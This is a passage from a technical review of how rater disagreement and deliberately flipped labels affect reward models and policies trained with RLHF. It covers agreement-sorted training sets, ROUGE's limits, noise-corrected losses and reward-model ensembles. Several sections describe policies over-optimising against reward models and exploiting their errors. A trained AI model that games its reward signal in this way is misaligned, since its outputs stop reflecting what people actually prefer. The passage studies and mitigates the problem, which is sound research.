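Gooding and Mansoor took pairs from the 2020 dataset that more than one person had rated, and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each:

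- the pairs with the highest agreement
- the pairs with the lowest agreement
- a spread of pairs that matched the distribution of agreement in the original data
- a random selection

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model from Google's T5 family of language models on each set and tested it on 1,267 random pairs. They then trained a much smaller model, T5-small, to write summaries that each reward model would score highly.

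A strength of the design is that every reward model was trained on the same number of pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues discarded doubtful labels in 2020, they also shrank the dataset, so their reward model may have performed worse only because it had less training data.

The spread set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. The random set did about as well as the spread set, and Gooding and Mansoor rank the two together as the best in their discussion. With 1,267 test pairs, an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so a small lead could be due to chance.

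The test pairs were chosen at random, so they had the same mixture of clear and close comparisons as the spread and random training sets. This also favoured those two sets over the highest-agreement set, which contained only clear comparisons. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well each training set prepares a model for a random batch of OpenAI's pairs. Separate scores for clear and close pairs would show whether the spread set helped with both.

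### Comparing the reward models with experts

Gooding and Mansoor also checked the reward models against expert ratings of news summaries, although all the training pairs came from Reddit. The ratings came from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which three experts scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. These were coherence (how well the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports everything in the summary), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (how well the summary selects the important content).

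These experts initially had low agreement, scoring 0.41 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.49 for crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing each other's scores, which raised their agreement to 0.71. The crowdworkers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. As with the OpenAI raters of 2019, a group could agree fairly well and still apply a different standard from the one the researchers wanted.

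The comparison with the experts ranks whole summarisation systems, not single summaries, once by the experts' average scores and once by the reward model's. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings match. It is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Gooding and Mansoor's figures for ROUGE, a standard automatic metric, match those of Fabbri and colleagues almost exactly, which indicates that both used this method.

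The table gives the correlations for the best model from each training set. The averages and the choice of best metric in the last row were derived from the published figures.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
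| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Best metric tested by Fabbri and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 | |

The lowest-agreement model comes last in every column, and on coherence it ranks the systems slightly worse than chance. The spread model does best on coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor emphasize this result because experts disagree most about those two qualities and automatic metrics capture them poorly.

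On factual consistency, though, the spread model scores 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the highest-agreement model. Summary length alone does better than the spread model, with a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' consistency ratings. On these figures, a developer who cared most about accuracy would choose the highest-agreement set. Averaged across the four qualities, the spread and highest-agreement models score about the same, and the random model scores higher than both.

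Gooding and Mansoor also write that their reward models outperform all the metrics in the earlier study. In each of the four columns, at least one of their models does, but no single training set produced a model that does so in all four.

### Seventeen systems are few to rank

The correlations are less precise than they look because they rest on a small number of systems. The text by Fabbri and colleagues gives 16, but their table of expert ratings lists 17 besides the human-written summaries, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) also counts 17. The published correlations confirm that 17 is correct. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, so without ties every tau must be a multiple of 2/136, or about 0.0147. The values for coherence, consistency and relevance fit this pattern, and many of them are impossible with 16 systems.

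The correlations can be converted into counts of how many of the 136 pairs of systems each model puts in the wrong order. On coherence, the spread model gets about 31 pairs wrong, the random model 36 and the highest-agreement model 44. On consistency, the spread model gets about 44 wrong and the highest-agreement model 17. The pairs aren't independent evidence, because misjudging a single system can put as many as 16 of them in the wrong order.

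For 17 systems, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.75 for the spread model's coherence score and about 0.01 to 0.62 for the highest-agreement model's. These intervals may be too narrow. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tried a version of the formula on the same expert ratings, and its 95% intervals contained the correlation for a fresh set of systems and articles only 87% of the time. The two models' intervals overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because all the reward models ranked the same systems. A paired test would be more sensitive, but Gooding and Mansoor don't report one.

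They also don't report training any reward model more than once. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because chance affects the starting values and the order of the examples. Huang and colleagues later trained all their models for the same Reddit task with four random seeds, and *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses agreement among raters as a signal of how strong a preference is, averages its validation results across 30 seeds.

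The experiment does contain something close to a repeat, though. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set was similar to the spread set, because both came from the limited pool of pairs with several ratings. If agreement is what matters, models trained on these two sets should perform similarly, but the random model's correlation with consistency is 0.69 and the spread model's is 0.35. Across the four qualities, the random model is on the whole closer to the highest-agreement model than to the spread model.

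Gooding and Mansoor take the differences between the spread and random models as a sign that careful sampling has an effect, but ordinary variation between training runs could explain them just as well. If so, a gap of 0.34 can arise by chance, and the spread model's leads over the highest-agreement model are smaller, at 0.19 on coherence and 0.23 on relevance. Its 0.40 deficit on consistency is only slightly larger, so the evidence against the spread set is also uncertain. The evidence against the lowest-agreement model is stronger because its poor results recur across nearly every measurement. The one exception was at another training checkpoint, where it was no longer last on consistency.

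The consistency ratings are also fragile because 12 of the 17 systems have average scores between 4.82 and 4.99 out of 5. Almost half of the 136 comparisons are therefore between systems that the experts found nearly perfect. Several of these systems copy sentences from the article, which makes factual errors rare. The average length of the copied passages has a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, so a reward model that had only learned to give copied text high scores, as OpenAI's did in 2019, would do well on consistency. That might account for some of the highest-agreement model's 0.75, but nobody has checked how much its scores depend on copying.

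### The trained summariser and ROUGE

Gooding and Mansoor also used the reward models to train policies, since a reward model is meant to improve a policy. They started from T5-small and used OpenAI's filtered collection of 123,169 Reddit posts, with about 5% held out for validation. The spread reward model led to the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting, and the lowest-agreement model led to the worst. The highest-agreement model didn't raise ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L, even though it had been accurate on the test pairs.

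ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "the dog chased the cat" and a model writes "the cat chased the dog", ROUGE-1 is 100%, ROUGE-2 is 75% and ROUGE-L is 60%, even though the model's summary reverses which animal chased the other.

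Similar reversals occur with real systems. In the data from Fabbri and colleagues, a system called Bottom-Up has higher ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores than a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article, but the experts rated the baseline higher on all four qualities, including coherence (4.16 against 2.73). Across all the systems, ROUGE-L correlates at 0.07 with coherence and 0.24 with relevance.

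ROUGE is even less reliable for the small differences that researchers usually report. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that when two systems differ by less than 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale, the score is almost no help in predicting which one people would prefer. The average improvement in the papers they surveyed was about 0.5 points. They also estimated a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings.

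ROUGE is especially unreliable on Reddit posts because the reference summaries aren't very good. OpenAI's 2020 team found that its raters usually preferred the trained models' summaries to the references, and that ROUGE tracked human judgement poorly. A policy that writes better summaries than the references may share fewer words with them. The highest-agreement policy's flat ROUGE scores could therefore mean that it learned nothing useful, or that it improved in ways ROUGE misses. A human comparison of the policies would show which is true, but Gooding and Mansoor don't report one.

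The "before overfitting" comparison uses the highest point on each training run's curve, which rises and then falls, but a developer would have to decide when to stop training without knowing where the peak was. A noisy curve also has a higher peak than a smooth one with the same average.

An accurate reward model could plausibly yield a disappointing policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that high-agreement pairs teach a reward model superficial signs of quality. Those signs would be enough to tell a good summary from a bad one, but a policy could learn to produce them without improving in other ways. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the ROUGE scores are too weak to confirm it.

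### Votes only roughly sort the pairs

The training sets are not divided by agreement as cleanly as their names imply. Some pairs in the 2020 dataset have 22 votes, but others have only a few, and a few annotators can all agree on a pair that would split a larger group evenly. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a vote share near 50% to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 votes. At 75% confidence, it takes about a third as many, which is still far more than developers normally collect.

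Small numbers of votes also bias the selection. If 70% of people prefer one summary, three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time, five raters 17% of the time, and 22 raters almost never. Selecting the highest-agreement pairs therefore tends to favour pairs with few votes, some of which would divide a larger group. The lowest-agreement set, in turn, can include pairs with a clear favourite, since a 2–1 split often comes from such a pair. Both errors reduce the contrast between the sets, so perfectly sorted sets might have produced larger differences.

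The vote margin also affects how reliable a label is. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the better summary and the majority wins by m votes. If the two summaries were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds that the majority picked the better one are (p / (1 − p))^m. A 2–1 label and a 12–11 label are each exactly as reliable as a single rater's choice, because opposing votes cancel out and leave a lead of one. If p is 0.6, both labels are right 60% of the time, while a 3–0 label is right 77% of the time. An 11–11 vote has no majority, so any winner recorded for it is arbitrary.

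### Why close pairs might help in a mixture

Reward models train poorly on low-agreement pairs alone, but mixing these pairs with others doesn't seem to hurt. A small example suggests why. Suppose raters score a summary as a times its coverage plus b times its accuracy, and the reward model has to learn a and b.

When one summary in a pair is far better in both respects, everyone picks it. We can infer from these votes that the weights are positive, but we learn little about their relative size, because a model could put nearly all the weight on coverage and still predict every such vote.

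If summary A leads by two points on coverage, summary B leads by one point on accuracy, and raters split evenly, then 2a must equal b. The model needs this ratio to learn how people trade coverage off against accuracy. OpenAI's wedding-dress pair, which divided raters four to three, involved the same trade-off. But an even split is also consistent with both weights being zero or both being negative. A model trained only on such pairs can therefore end up preferring worse summaries, which may be why the lowest-agreement model scored −0.13 on coherence.

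On this account, the model learns from clear pairs whether each quality counts for or against a summary, and it learns from close pairs how much each quality counts. The account also predicts that close pairs are useless when the two summaries are nearly identical, because an even split can't reveal the weights if neither summary is better on any quality. Since a single label can't record an even split, the model needs many close pairs with labels that point both ways to learn the trade-off.

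The explanation fits Gooding and Mansoor's results, but they didn't test it. A good first test would separate close pairs that involve a trade-off from those that are merely alike. If the explanation is right, only the pairs with a trade-off should improve a reward model when added to clear pairs.

Another explanation, based on the idea of a curriculum, is that a model might make better use of close pairs after learning from clear ones, just as people often learn more from difficult material once they have mastered the basics. Gooding and Mansoor's results can't show whether order matters, because their four sets differ in which pairs they contain, not in whether the pairs run from easy to hard.

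Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, did vary the order of training pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, on pairs of chatbot responses that language models had scored. They treated a pair as difficult if its scores were close. When they trained on 5,000 pairs at each of three difficulty levels, the results got worse as the pairs got harder. Training on easy pairs before hard ones worked better than a random order.

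DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a close pair, including the preferred one. To avoid this, Pang and colleagues switched to ordinary supervised training for the 7,387 closest pairs, so the model learned to imitate the preferred response. This worked better than discarding the pairs. But supervised training ignores the rejected response, so the gain may come only from the good writing in close pairs and doesn't show that the choice between the two responses carried useful information.

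The study makes the curriculum idea more credible for DPO. It is weaker evidence for reward models trained on human votes, because none of these experiments trained such models on the same pairs in different orders.

### Evidence against mixing

Lin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gooding and Mansoor. They trained a reward model on human preferences between chatbot replies and used it to estimate the gap between the two replies in each pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps and, for comparison, others on random selections of the same size. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting policies beat the replies that people had preferred in the test data.

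| Starting model | All pairs | Best random selection | Best large-gap selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% |

The large-gap selections did best with all three models, and the choice of 512 test prompts can't easily explain the margins. The table somewhat overstates the results for both kinds of selection, because it shows the best of several sizes. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, which is consistent with the poor results of Gooding and Mansoor's lowest-agreement set.

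On the test set, however, reward models trained on large-gap pairs matched human choices only about as often as those trained on random pairs. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assigned to the preferred reply, was higher. Training on large-gap pairs makes a model score replies further apart, so this measure can rise even if the model doesn't choose correctly more often.

Lopsided scores could still change the policy, because larger gaps in reward move it further from the starting model if the penalty for drifting stays the same. Some of the improvement may have come from this stronger optimization. Lowering the penalty when training with the other reward models would have tested this.

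Lin and colleagues' theory is also weaker than it looks. They compare the loss from one recorded choice with the loss from the true vote share, and argue that the squared difference between them is smallest when nearly everyone agrees. For a single pair whose recorded winner is the more popular reply, this error is (1 − p)² × d², where p is the winner's vote share and d is the gap in scores. They average the two factors separately, which is valid only if the factors are unrelated. But in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap determines the vote share. When the factors are multiplied for each pair, the error is zero for an exact tie, peaks when about 78% of raters agree, and then falls, so the formula doesn't justify discarding the closest pairs.

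Lin and colleagues also found that performance was best when they kept between 40% and 60% of the data, depending on the model, and that it mostly fell as they filtered more strictly. They suggest that a reward model trained on a very uniform set learns an oversimplified preference, which is close to what Gooding and Mansoor say about high-agreement pairs. Dropping the closest 40% of pairs in a large dataset may help even if training only on the clearest pairs does not.

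Other work from 2025 is similarly divided:

- *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust ones, and found that a reward model trained only on the robust pairs led to a better policy than one trained on everything.
- *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that difficult pairs made results worse for four models on two datasets, though larger models could benefit from harder pairs than smaller ones could.
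- *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes the opposite view and deliberately selects pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that a model learns most from cases it is unsure about.

None of these is a direct replication, because they sort pairs by how a model responds to them, whereas Gooding and Mansoor sorted by how people voted. A pair may be difficult for a model because people disagree about it, because someone recorded the wrong label, or because the model hasn't yet learned to spot a difference that everyone sees. Removing wrong labels should nearly always help, but removing pairs the model hasn't yet learned to judge would take away the examples it most needs. This could explain why filtering works well only sometimes. It also fits the result about larger models, which should find fewer pairs difficult for the third reason.

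### The closest later test

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes developing chat characters for social conversation, comes closer to repeating the original experiment. Three people judged each pair of replies by how engaging the replies were. The developers made three training sets. The first kept only the pairs on which all three people agreed. The second kept every vote on every pair, including contradictory ones. The third kept every pair but only one randomly chosen vote for each.

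They trained a pointwise and a pairwise reward model on each set. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the pointwise figure first.

| Training labels | Tested on one random vote per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0%, 59.1% | 66.8%, 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0%, 60.6% | 70.9%, 72.9% |
| Every vote | 58.9%, 61.5% | 70.6%, 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2%, 60.7% | 71.0%, 72.5% |

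The choice of training set made almost no difference. On unanimous test pairs, the three versions of each model scored within a point of each other. The choice of test set mattered much more. Training improved accuracy by four to six points on the unanimous pairs, but by at most about two and a half points, and sometimes not at all, when the test used one random vote per pair. When three people split 2–1, even a model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen vote only two times in three.

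This result makes Gooding and Mansoor's choice of test set look more important. They measured accuracy on a random mixture of pairs, where noise can hide real differences between reward models. The result also supports OpenAI's decision to buy one label per pair. The set with one random vote per pair needs only a third of the judgements used to find the unanimous pairs, and it trained equally good reward models. But the unanimous set did as well with fewer pairs, so each of its pairs was probably more useful for training.

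The experiment has no lowest-agreement set and no set deliberately spread across agreement levels, and it compares the reward models only by accuracy. The same project also showed the risk of relying on reward models. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version of the chat system the winner in more than 70% of its comparisons, yet real users' engagement fell.

Gooding and Mansoor also doubt that their result extends to every task. Engagement is a matter of taste, and they think tasks that require factual precision may need stricter agreement. The consistency scores in their table support this only weakly. The highest-agreement set scored 0.75 and the spread scored 0.35, but the random set scored 0.69, nearly as high as the highest-agreement set.

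## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

It is rarely possible to tell from votes alone how much disagreement is error, so some researchers add errors on purpose. They swap the winner and loser in a chosen share of preference pairs, picked at random, and compare a model trained on the result with one trained on the original labels. The prompts, outputs and number of pairs stay the same, so any change in the trained model comes from the added errors.

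Many of these experiments also replace the human raters with a large reward model, the gold model, whose scores count as the truth. A flipped label is then wrong by definition, and the gold model can score thousands of the trained policy's outputs cheaply. But it scores everything on a single scale, so the experiments can't show what happens when people hold different values.

### Clear differences shrink the most

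Suppose a share P of raters prefer output A, and a researcher flips each label with probability ε. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that survived or a vote for B that the researcher reversed, so the recorded share is

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Flipping 20% of labels at random reduces a 95% preference for one response to 77%, and a 60% preference to 56%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two responses is the log-odds of the vote share, so it falls from 2.94 to 1.21 for the clear pair (nearly 60%) and from 0.41 to 0.24 for the close pair (about 40%). The preferred response still scores higher in both pairs, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

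The clear pair loses more because flipping limits how large any gap can be. Even if all raters prefer A, 20% of the recorded votes go to B, so no gap can exceed log 4, or 1.39. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time works the same way. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the assumption is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels.

| Flip rate | 95% becomes | 60% becomes | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label |
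|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 77% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 68% | 54% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 59% | 52% | 25 |
| 45% | 54.5% | 51% | 100 |

The last column uses a result from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which shows that correcting for flips takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. Agreement falls at a similar pace. Two raters who agree 73% of the time would agree only 58% of the time if a researcher flipped 20% of each rater's votes.

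### What a smaller β can and can't repair

The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so if noise halved every score gap, a developer could halve β and get exactly the same policy.

Flipping shrinks the gaps by different proportions, so no single β can undo it. With clean data and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing the better output by 19 for the clear pair and by 1.5 for the close one. After 20% flips, the factors are 3.3 and 1.3. Lowering β to 0.41 brings the clear pair back to 19 but raises the close pair to 1.8, so the policy favors the better output too strongly where raters had only a slight preference. Lowering β to 0.6 brings the close pair back to 1.5 but leaves the clear pair at about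 7.5, so the policy writes plainly worse outputs more often than it should.

No set of scores fits the flipped votes exactly, either. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. Flipping 20% of the votes shrinks each of the smaller gaps to 0.57 and the gap between A and C to 0.99. The two smaller gaps now add up to 1.14, so the reward model can only fit all three gaps approximately.

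All this assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, flips also produce wrong rankings. Suppose each pair gets five independent labels. If 95% of raters would prefer the same response, the majority label is wrong about 0.1% of the time without flips and 8% of the time when 20% of labels are flipped. If only 60% would prefer the same response, the error rate rises from 32% to 39%. Flips therefore add slightly more errors on the pair where most people would find the difference obvious.

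A reward model averages over many similar pairs, so it won't copy all these mistakes, but training the policy will tend to exploit the ones that remain. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one output in a hundred. Someone reading a random output would rarely notice. But a batch of 100 outputs will contain at least one overrated output 63% of the time, and keeping the output with the highest score will then select it. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection over thousands of steps.

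### Accuracy hides lost confidence

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, kept 79%.

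They conclude that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant", but they measure accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy, which understates the damage because guessing already scores 50%. A reward model whose accuracy drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but only 65% of its lead over guessing.

As the flip rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities bunched up around 50%, while their accuracy changed far less. We would expect this bunching from the formula above, since a model that fitted 30% flips perfectly would never predict a preference above 70%. Bunching alone doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on which output scores higher.

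On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and how often the model is right) from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward model had most likely been overconfident, and the noise happened to reduce its confidence. Shen and colleagues trained no policies, so their results don't show whether the loss of confidence matters for policy training.

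### Win rates fall slowly, then quickly

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did train policies, on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter gold model learned from the original human preferences. A 770-million-parameter model then wrote eight outputs per prompt, which the researchers paired at random, and the gold model chose a winner in each pair. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the choices in one of three ways:

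- Random noise reverses the gold model's choice at a fixed rate, whatever the pair.
- Stochastic noise picks a winner with probability σ(gap/γ), so most of the wrong labels fall on close pairs. Raising γ makes the choices less predictable.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before comparing them, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

The researchers trained the policy with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, and used the gold model to measure how often its outputs beat the starting model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%.

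The steepening follows from the arithmetic in the table. Going from 10% to 20% flips removes a quarter of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Ten more points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points, as other papers often repeat, but only at noise rates that few datasets reach.

At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar damage. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a close pair should matter less than one on a clear pair. The measure may partly explain this, since it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

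In the stochastic setting, γ = 0.9 produced 20% noise on the summaries and γ = 1.25 produced 25%. At γ = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF assumes raters follow. The summary pairs are therefore ambiguous enough that raters who followed Bradley–Terry exactly would contradict the gold model on slightly more than 20% of them.

Gao and colleagues then tried a stronger drift penalty, which didn't help and sometimes hurt. They also tried discarding pairs that the gold model scored almost equally. This improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random noise, because random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Conditions were also ideal for filtering, since the filter used the gold model's own scores, which nobody training on real human votes has.

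### Several reward models are harder to fool than one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of labels and traced the effect through a separate reward model to the policy. They chose 25% to imitate typical disagreement between annotators, but flipping that many labels adds more noise than such disagreement implies. If two raters disagree on 25% of pairs purely through independent mistakes, each errs about 15% of the time. If each erred 25% of the time, they would disagree on 37.5% of pairs.

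A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and combined their scores in one of three ways:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for the variance among the five

They then used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, with n as high as 12,500. The ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% on clean labels and up to about 75% on noisy labels. On noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, meaning that the gold scores of the chosen answers eventually fell as n grew. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores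 prevented this.

With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and the policy lost considerable quality as a result. The two cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01, with almost no loss of quality. The drift penalty limits good and bad changes to the policy alike, whereas the ensemble mainly limits changes where the five reward models disagree.

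The same mechanism limits ensembles. Noise leaves some scores poorly determined, so the five models give different scores there, and noisy labels raised the variance among them from the start of training. But if most raters reward the same mistake, all five models will learn it and give similar scores. An ensemble trained on OpenAI's 2019 labels would probably have given copied summaries a high score with very little variance.

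### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the training loss can allow for it. Let d be A's lead over B in score, and let L(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss for a recorded vote for A. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

L_c(d) = [ (1 − ε)·L(d) − ε·L(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss that the opposite label would have produced, then scales up the result by dividing it by 1 − 2ε. If a is the loss under the true label and b is the loss under the reverse, the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb when the label is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)b − εa when it is flipped, which has probability ε. The terms in b cancel in the average, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]·a. This equals (1 − 2ε)a, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a. Training on flipped labels with the corrected loss is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean labels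 with the ordinary loss.

Because L(−d) is always L(d) + d, the formula simplifies to

L_c(d) = L(d) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·d

At a flip rate ε of 20%, the correction is a bonus of d/3 for widening the gap d in the recorded direction. If a share q of the recorded votes favours A, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference for A is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For example, a recorded share of 77% gives a prediction of 95%, which was A's share before the flips.

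Label smoothing is an older remedy that adds the two losses instead of subtracting one, as (1 − ε)·L(d) + ε·L(−d). It makes the model less confident but doesn't correct for the flipped labels. In the same example, it would lower the recorded 77% to 66%.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on a task in which GPT-2 Large continues film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and scored the results with a sentiment classifier that served as the true reward.

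| Training | PPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flips, label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The corrected loss did best with both methods. But the test was easy, because the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and set the flip rate themselves, and positive sentiment is simple to learn. The advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where they assumed a flip rate of 10%. There, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved on its starting win rate by 51% with the corrected loss and by 46% with ordinary DPO.

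The method assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that this chance is below 50%, and that the developer knows it or can find it by trial. If the assumed rate is too high, the method overcorrects. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%. A 95% preference appears in the data as 86%, and the formula turns this into 110%, which no score gap can produce. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until training stops.

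Small samples cause the same problem even when the assumed flip rate is correct. If nine out of ten votes happen to favour A, correcting for a 20% flip rate gives an estimated preference for A of 117%. With one label per pair, a model large enough to memorise its training data can lower the loss without limit by widening the score gap in favour of every recorded label, including the flipped ones. The ordinary loss also rewards wider gaps, but its gradient shrinks as the gap grows, while the gradient of the bonus term does not.

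The correction can also treat real preferences as errors. If 23% of people prefer B and nobody made a mistake, a developer who assumes 20% of labels were flipped will train the reward model as though only 5% prefer B.

### When errors depend on the pair or the rater

Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be uniform, since people misjudge long or confusing outputs more often than short, simple ones. If 95% of raters prefer output A but the outputs are so hard to read that 40% of labels flip, only 59% of the recorded labels favor A. An easy pair with a true preference of 70% and a flip rate of 5% is recorded at 68%, so its preference looks stronger than the first pair's. If more than 50% of a pair's labels flip, the ranking of its two outputs reverses.

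*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss for this situation. Like the loss Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, it passes the predicted preference through the flip formula before comparing it with the label, but it gives each pair its own flip rate. A small auxiliary model estimates that rate from features such as the lengths of the two responses, and the researchers alternate between training this model and training the policy. When the estimated rate is 50%, the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 50%, training pushes the policy towards the response that the label rejected.

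To test the method, they flipped labels based on features of the pairs and trained several models with DPO and its variants. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which the preferred and rejected responses differ sharply. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test pairs, then the win rate against the starting model, with another language model as judge.

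| Share of labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Corrected for a uniform rate | Corrected pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9%, 87.0% | 96.8%, 77.3% | 99.6%, 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5%, 34.1% | 96.7%, 82.8% | 99.2%, 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5%, 30.0% | 87.8%, 53.6% | 98.1%, 82.9% |
| 40% | 58.6%, 26.9% | 56.8%, 54.1% | 98.8%, 78.6% |

The uniform correction worked when 10% of labels were flipped but failed at higher rates. On UltraFeedback, which has closer pairs, its accuracy at 40% flips was 47.7%, worse than guessing. The pair-by-pair correction kept working on both datasets, and also with 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models.

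The experiment suits the method unusually well. The simulation flipped the label of every pair whose features put it above a threshold and left the rest unchanged, so the wrong labels were all in one region of the data. A model that can locate this region can correct the labels by reversing them. Human labeling mistakes are probably more scattered than the simulated ones.

If 77% of recorded votes favor one response, the true preference could be 95% with 20% of votes flipped, 77% with none flipped, or 5% with 80% flipped. The votes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so choosing between them requires assumptions about which features cause mistakes. If people really like longer answers, an auxiliary model that uses length to identify mistakes could treat that preference as an error, and the policy would then be trained against it.

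Estimates of noise in real datasets have the same ambiguity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that looks for suspicious labels, and flagged 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF. The paper reasonably treats these as potentially noisy, but a flagged label could just as easily reflect a close pair or a minority opinion as a mistake.

Errors that depend on the rater are easier to handle if developers assign pairs at random. If half the raters make no errors and the other half flip 40% of their labels, the pooled data then behaves like data with a uniform 20% flip rate. Knowing who supplied each label still helps, because developers can give the careful raters' labels more weight. This increases the information in the same dataset by about 45%, by the measure in the first table. But if careless raters mostly judge one kind of prompt,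 their errors cluster on those pairs, and a correction that assumes a uniform flip rate no longer fits.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

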